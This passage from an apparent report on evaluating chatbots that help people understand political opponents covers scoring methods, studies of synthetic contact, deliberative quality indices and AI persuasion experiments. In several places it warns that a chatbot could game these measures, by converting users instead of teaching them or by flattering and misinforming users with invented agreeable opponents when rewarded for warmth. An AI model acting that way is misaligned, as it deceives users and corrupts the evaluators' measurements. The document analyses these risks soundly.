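Suppose the average rating of texts by people who discussed rent with the chatbot rises from 3.8 to 4.9 on a 7-point scale, while the control group's rises from 3.8 to 4.2. The effect is $1.1-0.4=0.7$ points. If sincere opponents' texts average 5.2, the chatbot's users began 1.4 points below them and ended 0.3 below. Comparison with the sincere texts also protects against the mistake that the absolute pass mark produced for vegans, and it shows when people already stated the other side's view so well that no chatbot could help.

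The score works for groups but hardly at all for a single conversation. In Brand and colleagues' data, ratings of imitations had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. With ten judges per text, the average rating of one text has a standard error of about $1.8/\sqrt{10}\approx0.57$, and the difference between two texts with separate judges has a standard error of about 0.8. A gain of 1.1 points for Ana alone could therefore easily be luck. With 200 people in each group, the error from the ratings falls to about 0.08, so an evaluator could compare two versions of a chatbot quite precisely. Using the score to reward individual replies in training would be much harder, and expensive, since every text needs several human readers. AI judges would be cheaper but would need testing first, because when Mastroianni and colleagues gave 48 of their statements to ChatGPT in 2024, it accepted even more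 fakes than people did.

To make memorised lines less useful, the evaluator can have the judges ask each writer a question the chatbot never discussed, such as what an opponent of the cap would say to a tenant facing eviction. She can also report the ratings from landlords and economists separately, to show whether the chatbot taught users to sound like only one group.

A chatbot could also raise the score by converting people. If it persuades Ana that rent caps are unjust, her second text will be sincere, and opponents will find it convincing. This is plausible, since Zhu and colleagues' participants moved toward the side they heard from the chatbot. The evaluator should therefore record Ana's own opinion before and after, and also have her write the case *for* the cap each time, with supporters as the judges. If her opinion moves toward the opponents and her account of her old side gets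 worse, much of the apparent gain in understanding is probably persuasion. The evaluator should publish the change in opinion next to the change in the score, rather than drop the converts from the analysis. Dropping them would leave the users who were hardest to persuade, and comparing those users with a complete control group would be unfair.

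## False beliefs about what opponents think

Ana could write a convincing case against rent caps and still be badly wrong about the people who oppose them. She might believe that most of them want landlords to be free to charge whatever they like, when most would accept some limit. The fourth candidate target is to reduce such errors. This target has a ground truth because an evaluator can ask opponents of rent caps what they believe, even though their answers can't settle whether they are right.

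### Scoring a guess about other people

Suppose the evaluator asks opponents of the cap how strongly they agree, from 1 to 5, that landlords should be free to set any rent. She then asks Ana to guess their average answer. If Ana guesses $g$ and the real average is $m$, her error is $|g-m|$. If the average is 3.2 and Ana guesses 4.5, her error is 1.3. If she guesses 3.5 after talking with a chatbot, her error falls to 0.3. The calculation doesn't use her own opinion of rent caps.

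The evaluator should also keep the signed difference, $g-m$, which shows whether Ana exaggerates or understates her opponents' position. This can't replace the absolute error, because if one person guesses a point too high and another a point too low, their signed errors average to zero.

People also have beliefs about what opponents think of *them*, which psychologists call metaperceptions. In the dispute over the care home, the daughter's guess about how selfish her brother considers her is a metaperception, but her guess about how much he fears the move is not. *Why partisans feel hated* examines one kind, people's beliefs about how much animosity the other party has toward their own. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites evidence that Democrats and Republicans both overestimate how much the other side dehumanizes them.

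An evaluator can score metaperceptions in the same way. For example, in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 252 Republicans to rate their warmth toward Democrats from 0 to 100, and the average was 35.9. A Democrat who guessed that the average was 10 would have been wrong by about 26 points. She could correct that error and still not know what Republicans think of environmental policy, so a developer has to decide which kind of belief the chatbot should improve.

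### How wrong people are

Lira Luttges and colleagues also asked these Republicans, and 248 Democrats, how much they agreed with six statements about the environment, such as whether they worried about wasting the planet's resources. Each person then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. On the 1 to 5 scale, Republicans averaged 3.73, above the midpoint, but Democrats guessed 2.16, below it. Democrats averaged 4.15, and Republicans guessed 3.96.

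Republicans' average guess was only 0.19 too low, but individual Republicans were off by 0.70 on average because some guessed too high and others too low. Democrats mostly guessed too low, so their average guess was off by 1.57, nearly as much as their average individual error of 1.68.

Errors about who belongs to a party can be even larger. In a survey that *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites, people guessed that 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the actual figure was 6 per cent. They also guessed that 38 per cent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when only 2.2 per cent did.

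Researchers call the general pattern "false polarization". *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* defines it as overestimating both how much the two sides disagree and how consistent each side's members are. Whether a survey finds both errors depends on the format of its questions. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, gave people 20 tokens for each party and asked them to place each one on an 11-point scale where they thought one member of that party stood. The topics were abortion, border control and guns. The average position of the tokens shows how extreme someone thinks a party is, and their standard deviation shows how varied they think its members' views are.

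In the representative sample, neither party consistently exaggerated how extreme the other was. Democrats' estimates of the average Republican were off by an average of −0.07 points, and Republicans' estimates of the average Democrat by 0.02. As with the environmental statements, individuals made large errors that cancelled out. But both sides thought the other's views were far more uniform than they were. They underestimated the standard deviation by about 1.5 points, or more than half, and made nearly the same mistake about their own party.

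A developer who scores only whether people get the average right would miss errors about how opponents' views are spread. Suppose half the opponents of the rent cap are at 6 and half at 10 on a 0 to 10 scale of hostility to rent regulation. Ana, using tokens to show where she thinks they fall, places them all at 8. She has the average right, but hasn't realised that half of the opponents are close to the middle and might accept a compromise.

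Some of the wrong answers people give in surveys may also be insincere. When Dias, Lelkes and Pearl offered money for accurate answers, people in some cases described the parties as less extreme, though no more varied. A person who dislikes the other party may enjoy giving an unflattering answer she doesn't fully believe. If so, a chatbot that made her answer more carefully would improve her score without teaching her anything.

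### Ten minutes with a simulated opponent

After the 500 participants guessed, Lira Luttges and colleagues had each one talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a member of the other party. The researchers call this "synthetic contact". The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had instructions to answer as an American consumer who identified with that party, but no list of positions to take. The participants' task was to learn how the other side thought about environmental policy, and afterward they guessed again.

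The average error fell from 1.19 to 0.80 points, an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations. Democrats started with the larger error, which fell from 1.68 to 1.05, while Republicans' fell from 0.70 to 0.54. Warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100. The paper reports this as 0.37 standard deviations, apparently based on the spread in people's *changes* in warmth. Measured against the spread in their initial warmth, the gain is about half that size.

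Everyone in this study talked to the same kind of chatbot, so we can't tell how much their guesses would have improved if they had answered the questions twice without a chatbot. The researchers advise more caution about the accuracy gain than about warmth, which they later tested with control groups.

In the first of those tests, 679 Democrats either talked with a simulated Republican, debated with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, or played the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards, their average warmth toward Republicans was 29.2 in the first group and about 17 in each of the others. Talking to a pleasant machine can't explain the difference, because in GPT-5.4-mini's ratings of the transcripts, the cats-and-dogs chatbot was about as friendly as the simulated Republican and slightly more empathetic.

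That comparison is harder to interpret in the two later experiments, where the simulated opponent had new instructions to be warm, mention shared values and admit where its own side was wrong. The cats-and-dogs chatbot was still instructed to find points of argument, and raters now scored the simulated opponent higher for friendliness and empathy. Some of the warmth in these experiments may have come from the simulated opponent's friendly manner.

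In one experiment, 67 per cent of people who had spent five minutes with a simulated opponent chose to talk to a real one rather than write about their own death for three minutes, compared with 61 per cent of the control group. The other experiment followed 1,104 Democrats for a week. Just after the chat, those who had it felt 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the control group did. A week later the difference was only about 1 point, which wasn't statistically significant in the planned analysis, though an analysis based on ranks found that about a fifth of the effect remained. Pooling this follow-up with one from the Space Invaders experiment also suggested a small lasting effect, mainly among the more extreme partisans, but that analysis was unplanned.

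None of these follow-ups measured whether people still knew what Republicans thought. A developer whose target is accuracy has only one study as evidence. It had no control group, and people answered immediately after the conversation.

It would help if people were willing to discuss politics with their opponents. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked another group how many minutes of writing about their own death would be as unpleasant as a three-minute political chat with an opponent. The mean was 9.65 minutes for a human opponent and 5.06 for a chatbot. But the medians were 3.38 and 3.00, so most of the difference came from a minority who badly wanted to avoid talking to a person.

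### A chatbot more extreme than the people it plays

The simulated partisans themselves exaggerated their parties' positions. On the six environmental statements, the Republican chatbot scored 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The Democratic chatbot scored 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15.

Whether a chatbot like this helps depends on where the learner starts. A Democrat who thinks Republicans average 2.5 has an error of $3.73-2.5=1.23$. If she adopts the Republican chatbot's position, her error falls to $3.73-3.08=0.65$. A Republican who thinks Democrats average 4.0 starts with an error of only 0.15, and if he adopts the Democratic chatbot's position, his error rises to $4.58-4.15=0.43$. In general, adopting a chatbot's position $c$ makes someone more accurate only if

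$$|c-m|<|g-m|.$$

Anyone whose initial guess was between 3.72 and 4.58 would have become less accurate about Democrats by believing the chatbot completely. The Republicans' average guess, 3.96, is in that range.

Republicans nevertheless became more accurate on average, because some had started much further away and people rarely adopt a new position completely. If the Republican who began at 4.0 moves a quarter of the way toward 4.58, he reaches about 4.15, which is exactly right. He ends up less accurate than he started only if he moves more than about half the way, which a more convincing chatbot would make more likely.

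Average error can fall even as people come to share the same bias. If every Republican had fully adopted the Democratic chatbot's position, their average error would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.43. But their scattered errors, which nearly cancelled out, would have become a shared belief that Democrats are more extreme than they are. The signed error would show this change, going from 0.19 too low to 0.43 too high. A shared exaggeration could be worse for politics than bad guesses in different directions.

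These calculations assume that people learned how the chatbot answered the survey, but they saw only what it said in conversation. Only 1.5 per cent of its messages reinforced stereotypes of the party, and many contradicted them. The Republican chatbot, for instance, told one user that it cared about protecting the environment but wanted to balance this with jobs. A Democrat could have come away thinking that Republicans were greener than the chatbot's score of 3.08 indicated.

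Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest calibrating the chatbots against real survey data. That would correct the average view they present, but a single simulated opponent can't show how much real opponents differ from one another. A developer could create several, in proportion to the views found in the survey, and let the user talk to more than one. Or the chatbot could report the survey's results instead of simulating an opponent.

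The choice of survey questions also matters, because the six statements were mostly about personal habits and concerns, while the conversations were about policy. A Democrat could be wrong about how much Republicans dislike waste but right that they oppose a particular regulation. If the developer scored her only on her belief about waste, she might conclude that the parties agree more about policy than they do.

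### Whether an untypical opponent warms people more

In a second experiment, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and describe their position on it. Each participant then had a short exchange with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to represent the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a Republican chatbot that also opposed them.

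The researchers used people who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party as the baseline. Warmth toward the other party was 4.27 points higher among people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from that party, and 2.28 points higher among those who talked to a disagreeing one. About a quarter of all participants misjudged whether their chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them. Excluding these participants changed the two effects to 4.95 and 0.72 points, and the second was no longer statistically significant. The results after this exclusion are less reliable than the original ones, because only 63 per cent of people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from the other party noticed the disagreement, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

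An opponent who takes a position people don't expect from that party probably warms people more than one who takes the expected position. Participants also found the agreeing opponent less believable, rating it below the midpoint for how accurately it represented its party.

This doesn't show that an inaccurate opponent works better than an accurate one. Participants' ratings are poor evidence of accuracy, because people underestimate how varied the other party is. They may have dismissed someone as atypical even though many real opponents share that person's position. Neither this experiment nor the synthetic contact studies included a chatbot matched to survey data, the comparison a developer would need.

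Kim and colleagues measured how far apart people thought they were from the other party, not the actual distance. Meeting an opponent who agreed with them reduced that perceived distance by 11.3 points out of 100. The experiment would record the same reduction whether people's estimates of the other party became more or less accurate. Suppose a woman puts her own position at 80 and the other party's at 25, then raises her estimate of the other party to 36 after the conversation. Her error falls from 20 to 9 if the party's real average is 45, but rises from 0 to 11 if it is 25.

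The agreeing chatbot was built to match each user's view, so it told tariff opponents that the other party's members opposed tariffs, and it would have told tariff supporters the reverse. A real cross-section of political opponents couldn't agree with everyone. If a developer rewards a chatbot for warmth alone, it could learn to flatter and misinform users by inventing whichever opponent each of them would like best.

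Warmth toward opponents is also only half of the usual measure of affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other political side. Kim and colleagues subtracted participants' warmth toward the other party from their warmth toward their own. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them reduced this difference by 3.12 points, mainly by making people like their own party less. A drop of this kind clearly doesn't show that people know more about their opponents. Whether lower polarization is worth having in itself is a question for the discussion of deliberation.

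Participants were less willing to have another such discussion after talking to an opponent who agreed with them than after talking to a member of their own party who agreed. When 1,627 of them answered again at least four weeks later, the difference in warmth toward the other party was gone.

### Whether correcting the error reduces hostility

People who think worse of their opponents' views tend to like those opponents less. In the studies by Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, people who saw the other party as more extreme felt colder toward it, and people who saw it as more varied felt warmer. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes a vicious circle in which each side exaggerates the other's wickedness and becomes more hostile in return. If the exaggeration causes the hostility, correcting the exaggeration should reduce it. But the hostility could also cause the exaggeration, or something else, such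 as partisan news, could cause both.

Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents helped in some experiments. In one with 202 students and other residents of the southeastern United States, learning that a political opponent condemned basic moral wrongs made people less likely to dehumanize him and slightly more interested in joining a group that brings the parties together (Puryear, *Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide*). *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reported a benefit among elected politicians, who have more power to damage democracy than most voters do.

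*Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) reported that such corrections did not reliably reduce people's support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence.

The most thorough criticism comes from Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. They looked at surveys that asked 9,810 people the same questions more than once. People's answers about the other party varied widely from one survey to the next. They infer that most people hold these beliefs weakly, so the beliefs are unlikely to cause much hostility. They also infer that the ordinary drift in people's beliefs would overwhelm the effects of many corrections within a month.

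Survey answers that change over time don't necessarily mean that a belief is weakly held. Someone could firmly believe that "most of them are extremists" but give a different percentage each time a survey asks. Average warmth toward the other party is much steadier, changing by only a point or two a month according to *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, but an average can be steady while individuals change a great deal.

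The drift is a problem for the target in any case. If Ana's guesses alternate between 20 points too high and 20 points too low, her absolute error is always 20 points, even though she has no bias on average. A chatbot could reduce that error just by making her answers steadier. To tell whether the chatbot corrected a bias, an evaluator also needs the signed error and a control group that answers the same questions at the same times.

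Dias and colleagues then reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak. They also ran their own experiments with 2,846 Americans. Correcting people's beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices had no consistent effect on their hostility, or on their own support for violence or undemocratic practices. These experiments are stronger evidence than the drift because people's beliefs did become more accurate.

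The effects of other ways of reducing hostility also tend to wear off. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) found that attempts to reduce partisan animosity had a mean effect of 5.4 points, which was gone within two weeks. Both chatbot experiments had immediate effects about this large or somewhat larger, and these faded too. Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that people can repeat a conversation with a chatbot whenever they like, but their studies did not test whether repetition makes the warmth last.

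Even a lasting gain in warmth might not change much else. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found no consistent relationship between disliking the other party and supporting political violence or breaches of democratic norms. Kim and colleagues also found that their conversations had no effect on support for violence or undemocratic practices, although few of their participants supported either to begin with.

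All of this counts against the claim that accuracy about opponents reduces hostility, but it has little bearing on whether such accuracy is worth having for other reasons. If Ana believes that every opponent of the cap rejects any limit on rents, she won't propose a cap that exempts new buildings, even if half of those opponents would vote for it. Learning the truth could help her get a law she wants, even if she still dislikes landlords as much as ever. It would also give her a better idea of which arguments to answer.

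The synthetic contact data support treating the two claims separately. Among Democrats, those whose accuracy improved more also tended to warm more (a correlation of 0.22). Among Republicans the correlation was −0.01, yet they still warmed by about 3.5 points, so correcting their guesses doesn't seem to be what warmed them. A developer who wants people to know what their opponents think should therefore measure that knowledge directly, preferably some weeks later and with questions the conversation didn't cover. Higher warmth wouldn't show that people had gained this knowledge, and a chatbot could succeed in teaching it without raising warmth.

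### When the accurate answer makes opponents look worse

Most corrections in these experiments made opponents look better, because researchers chose beliefs that people exaggerate. But some people think too well of their opponents. In *Mind the Gap*, a survey experiment in the United States, about 19 per cent of respondents considered political violence justified, and people found it easier to justify when the victims belonged to the other party. Learning the 19 per cent figure would make someone who had guessed 50 per cent more accurate, and also someone who had guessed 5 per cent. It would reassure the first person, but the second might reasonably become more wary.

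*Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens' Perspectives* describes a Canadian experiment that reminded voters of a party's undemocratic behaviour. If the party was a rival, voters with strong opinions about the event could come to see it as less democratic. Voters didn't revise their view of their own party when it had misbehaved. A chatbot that gave everyone the same facts about both parties might therefore make each side think worse only of the other.

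A developer who wants accuracy has to accept such results. If she also wants less hostility, the two goals conflict, and she has to decide before training begins which comes first. Leaving out the questions with unpleasant answers would avoid the conflict, but it would give users an overly favourable picture of their opponents. That could put them at risk, for example if they had to decide whether to trust a rival party with emergency powers.

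A chatbot needs to give more than a percentage to report support for political violence fairly. The 19 per cent figure in *Mind the Gap* covers supporters of both parties, and studies that asked about extreme violence such as homicide found lower support. A chatbot that told a Democrat "19 per cent of Republicans support political violence" would misreport the survey and encourage her to imagine something worse than many respondents had in mind.

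Voters may also differ from the politicians they elect. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* finds that Democrats and Republicans underestimate each other's support for democratic principles. But it acknowledges that Democrats who watched some Republicans storm the US Capitol after the 2020 election had good reason to suspect that some Republican voters held undemocratic values, especially as Republicans kept electing politicians whom scholars accuse of undermining democracy. A chatbot could correctly tell such a Democrat that most Republican voters say they support democratic principles. That would not tell her what the party's leaders will do in office, which may be what worries her.

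## Measuring the quality of a deliberation

The fifth candidate target is deliberative quality, which is how well a discussion or a person's reasoning meets standards such as giving reasons, listening and answering objections. Anyone who watches a city council debate rent caps can notice whether the speakers do these things, even though there is no agreed answer on whether the city should cap rents. A developer could apply the same standards to what people say about rent caps after using a chatbot, or to the chatbot's own contributions.

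### Judging the process when nobody can check the answer

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known argument for judging a discussion by its procedure. On his account, a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect accepts its consequences, including the bad ones, and people discover which norms meet this condition by giving and criticising reasons. If he is right, acceptance through a good discussion makes a norm valid, so the discussion does more than find an answer that someone could have checked independently.

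*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) draws six rules from this account: everyone may take part, and speakers justify their demands, consider the common good, respect each other, look for a solution all sides could accept, and mean what they say.

Other theorists value deliberation because they expect it to produce better decisions. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that theorists disagree about whether it does. On a value question, nobody could test the claim without already knowing which decisions are better. Habermas's argument avoids that problem, but only for people who accept his rules.

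Political scientists also built events around the idea. *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010) mentions deliberative polling and citizen summits among them. James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The second set of answers estimates what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issue. Statistical estimates of "enlightened preferences" have a similar aim, but a deliberative poll gives people the information instead of predicting its effect.

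The change in people's answers between the two surveys can't show whether the discussion was good, since answers also change when a confident group pushes people further in the direction they already leaned. Researchers therefore developed separate measures of quality.

### Coding a speech

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) turns Habermas's rules into codes. A coder reads a debate one speech at a time and keeps only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what people should or shouldn't do. The coder then gives the speech a code in each of seven categories.

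| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker objects to an interruption, or a formal ruling cuts her off | 1: she can speak normally |
| Level of justification | 0: she gives no reason | 3: she gives at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: she refers to the interests of particular groups | 2: she appeals to the common good |
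| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0: she makes only negative remarks | 2: she makes at least one positive remark |
| Respect for other people's demands | 0: she makes only negative remarks | 2: she makes at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: she ignores them | 3: she acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: she sticks to her position | 2: she proposes a compromise that fits the current agenda |

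Suppose Ana tells the council: "You should cap rents. If tenants know what they'll pay next year, they can stay near their jobs and their children's schools. The poorest families need that most. Landlords warn that builders will start fewer flats, and that's a serious point, but I still want the cap." Nobody interrupts her, so she gets 1 for participation. She gets 2 for justification because she explains once how the cap would lead to something good. For content she gets a 0 for mentioning tenants and also a 2 for appealing to the needs of the worst off, since the categories allow both. She gets 1 for respect for groups and 1 for respect for other people's demands, because both are implicit. She gets 3, the top code, for counterarguments because she calls the landlords' warning a serious point, and 0 for constructive politics because she keeps her position.

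These codes don't depend on whether the landlords are right about building. They also can't show whether Ana gave the warning any weight or was just being polite. Steenbergen and colleagues left Habermas's rule about sincerity out of the index because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants.

To test the index, two of its creators independently coded a debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. They found 56 speeches with demands and agreed on 91.5 per cent of 504 judgements. Some of those judgements were easy, because every speech got 1 for participation and every speaker stuck to their position. The coders agreed only 73 per cent of the time on the level of justification, which most people would consider more important to a good argument. Their own politics could also affect such judgements, and the designer's views raise the same problem.

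An evaluator can use the codes to compare two discussions, but they don't show when a discussion is good enough. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research has not produced thresholds for high and low deliberative quality. A developer who reports that users' average justification score rose from 1.4 to 1.7 has shown an improvement but would still have to argue that it matters.

### Comparing people's reasons with their preferences

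The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures whether members of a group who think alike about an issue also want similar policies, and whether those who think differently want different ones. It doesn't measure how people talk. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) call this consistency between views and policy preferences deliberative reason. They don't expect people to agree on a policy, only to share an understanding of which considerations matter and how these lead to one policy or another. Other researchers call this shared understanding meta-consensus.

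Each person first rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, which can be facts, values or experiences. For example, a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia rated the statement "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas". Each person then ranks a few policies. The Daintree jury ranked five, from closing the road to surfacing it with bitumen.

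For every pair of people, the researcher calculates how similar their considerations are and how similar their rankings are. Both calculations use Spearman's correlation, written $\rho$, which is 1 if two people put everything in the same order and −1 if their orders are exactly opposite. As Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula, the group's score is

$$\text{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\bigl|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\bigr|,$$

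where $C_i$ is person $i$'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ is her ranking of the policies, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. The best score is 1. Flechtner gives the lowest as −1, but the formula can go down to −3, because the two correlations can differ by as much as 2.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a landlord called Carla rank four policies: a full cap, a cap that exempts new buildings, a rent subsidy and no action. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the cap with the exemption to the full cap but otherwise agrees with her. Carla's order is the reverse of Ana's. For four policies, the correlation between two people's rankings is $1-\sum d^2/10$, where $d$ is the difference between the ranks the two people give a policy. The correlation between Ana's and Ben's rankings is therefore $1-2/10=0.8$. The table shows the three people's scores before a discussion and after each of two possible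 discussions.

| Pair | Before | Carla changes her ranking | Carla changes her considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 and 0.8 (gap 0.2) | 0.6 and 0.8 (gap 0.2) | 0.6 and 0.8 (gap 0.2) |
| Ana and Carla | 0.4 and −1.0 (gap 1.4) | 0.4 and 0.4 (gap 0) | −0.7 and −1.0 (gap 0.3) |
| Ben and Carla | 0.5 and −0.8 (gap 1.3) | 0.5 and 0.8 (gap 0.3) | −0.6 and −0.8 (gap 0.2) |
| DRI | −0.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

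In each cell, the first number is the pair's agreement on considerations and the second is their agreement on policies. Before the discussion, Carla sees the issue much as the others do but wants the opposite, so the score is $1-2(2.9/3)=-0.93$. In the middle column, she realises that the cap with the exemption would meet most of her concerns and ranks it first, followed by the subsidy, the full cap and no action. In the last column, she keeps her ranking, but the discussion shows how differently she sees the issue. The score rises a lot in both columns, although in the last one the group disagrees more than it did at the start.

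Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, mostly of randomly selected citizens in Western countries, and it rose in 16. The Daintree jury went from −0.07 to 0.49. Its members had agreed on many considerations beforehand, but misleading claims by campaigners on both sides had kept that agreement from affecting which policies they preferred. In a Swedish study, two deliberating groups improved, but a control group that only answered the surveys didn't. Early group-building activities, such as having members write their own rules for discussion, made the biggest difference.

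The index can also give sound reasoning a low score. Carla may have been reasoning well in the "before" column. She might agree with Ana about tenants, builders and fairness but believe that a city has no right to set the price of someone's property, and consider that decisive. On a 30-statement survey, this one difference would barely lower their agreement on considerations, even though it reverses her ranking. The survey's author could add more statements about property rights, but the score would then depend on how many she added.

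A group can also score perfectly because its members are identical. Five copies of Ana would agree completely on considerations and on policies, so every gap would be zero and the DRI would be 1. Groups of people are rarely this uniform, but a developer can easily produce such a group with software.

### Civil discussions between language models

Flechtner measured the diversity of a group alongside both kinds of quality. Each group had five AI agents and was given one of twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The eleven set-ups used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, and two of them mixed agents from different model families. Every group answered the DRI survey twice. In between, some groups held a two-round discussion with a basic instruction to deliberate, some held one with detailed norms of good deliberation,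 and the rest had no discussion. With five repetitions of each combination, this made $11\times12\times3\times5=1{,}980$ runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion.

AQuA, an automated version of the DQI trained on human coding, gave the AI discussions an average of 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4. Human discussions at Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, averaged 2.98. The difference wasn't quite statistically significant, and the AI scores varied much less than the human ones.

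The results differed on the other two measures. The agents with detailed norms improved their DRI by about 0.029, compared with 0.099 for 407 people in the original assemblies. The paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller gain is reliable. Its table gives a p-value of 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons, but according to its text, the effect isn't significant after correction at the level of topics. The gain was largest, about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The score fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, two questions where values matter more.

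Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between members' survey answers. The human groups started at 18.8 and came closer together, to 17.6. The AI groups started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure, and moved slightly apart. Mixing model families raised the starting figure only to about 9.5.

The transcripts help explain how a model can be civil and still do badly. The five agents acknowledged each other's points, gave reasons and built elaborate policies together, all of which earns high scores for procedure. But they rarely held incompatible positions, even at the start, so they could easily respect each other's counterarguments and seldom had to reconcile anything. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of the same view.

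In a smaller pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents contrasting value profiles based on groups of real survey answers. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI still didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies. In the human assemblies, agreement had grown on both, with the larger increase on policies. The agents may have played their profiles too rigidly, much as the simulated Republicans and Democrats in the synthetic contact experiment exaggerated their parties' positions.

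These results are good evidence that a discussion can be civil without anyone weighing opposing views, but weaker evidence that models reason badly about values. Flechtner suggests that the agents' similar training gives them a shared understanding of the issue, and a group that already has one gains little from two rounds of discussion. Developers have also released newer models since. No people took part, so the results don't show how talking with a chatbot affects a person's reasoning. To find out, an evaluator would have to give the DRI survey to groups of users before and after their conversations.

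### AI in discussions between people

The earliest large experiment with AI in political discussions between people gave the AI a much smaller role. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) describe an October 2022 experiment with 1,574 participants. They paired supporters of stricter American gun laws with people who wanted the laws to stay the same or become looser. In some of the online chats, OpenAI's GPT-3 occasionally intercepted one person's messages and suggested three other wordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original, and accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

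The writers' partners benefited most. If the writer had received at least one suggestion, the partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher and was 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to opponents on gun policy. With all four planned suggestions, that willingness was about 6 points higher. The writers also became more willing to listen, though they didn't find the conversation better. Neither person's views on gun laws changed more than in ordinary chats. Nearly three months later, Argyle and colleagues found no remaining effects.

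They defined a good conversation as one in which people feel understood and respected, and measured it by asking the participants. This definition differs from the DQI's, since the partner might feel understood by someone who offered no reasons. The problem of sincerity is also worse here. A restatement usually shows that the writer has grasped the partner's point, but GPT-3 wrote these restatements and the writer only had to click. An evaluator could test whether the writer understood by asking them to explain the partner's view afterwards without help, as in an Ideological Turing Test.

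Two years later, Tessler and colleagues gave AI a larger role with the Habermas Machine. A language model drafts a statement that a divided group might endorse, the members rate and criticise it, and the model revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. Flechtner considers it probably the most influential use of AI in deliberation, but objects that the ratings show only that people found the wording acceptable. Members may have considered each other's reasons, or the model may have found a sentence vague enough for everyone, and the ratings can't distinguish the two. For example, nearly everyone at the council meeting would like the statement "The city should protect tenants while encouraging new building", but it wouldn't settle what the city should do.

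Flechtner accepts that the system may work as intended, and proposes settling the matter with a measure like the DRI. Another part of the critique is less convincing. Flechtner cites evidence that models give less coherent answers than people on DRI surveys, and infers that models may be poor at predicting which statements a group will like. But a model can predict other people's preferences without having coherent ones of its own, and the participants' ratings directly tested its ability to predict them.

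### Movement to the middle is a different target

More recent experiments have replaced the human partner with a chatbot and counted it as a success if people became less polarized. Polarization is easier to measure than deliberative quality, and a developer could easily mistake a drop in polarization for better deliberation.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports a December 2024 experiment that asked 811 Americans how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint, "keep the current level of support". Participants then had six minutes to talk with a version of GPT-4o, which was instructed either to move them toward the midpoint with fact-checked arguments or to discuss the topic without changing their opinions.

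If a person's answer is $b$ before the chat and $a$ after it, her depolarization is

$$|b-4|-|a-4|.$$

People who talked to the persuasive chatbot ended 0.39 points closer to the middle than the others did. Walter describes this as a reduction of about 20 percentage points. Nobody can be more than 3 points from the middle, so 0.39 is 13 per cent of the possible distance, and Walter's figure is probably relative to where people started. Most participants didn't change their answer. The effect was still detectable a month later, in a survey disguised as an unrelated study.

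In his second trial, on immigration, a chatbot, paid human persuaders and a plain list of arguments each reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points. The list produced the largest drop, though the differences were not significant. Discussion therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary to reduce polarization.

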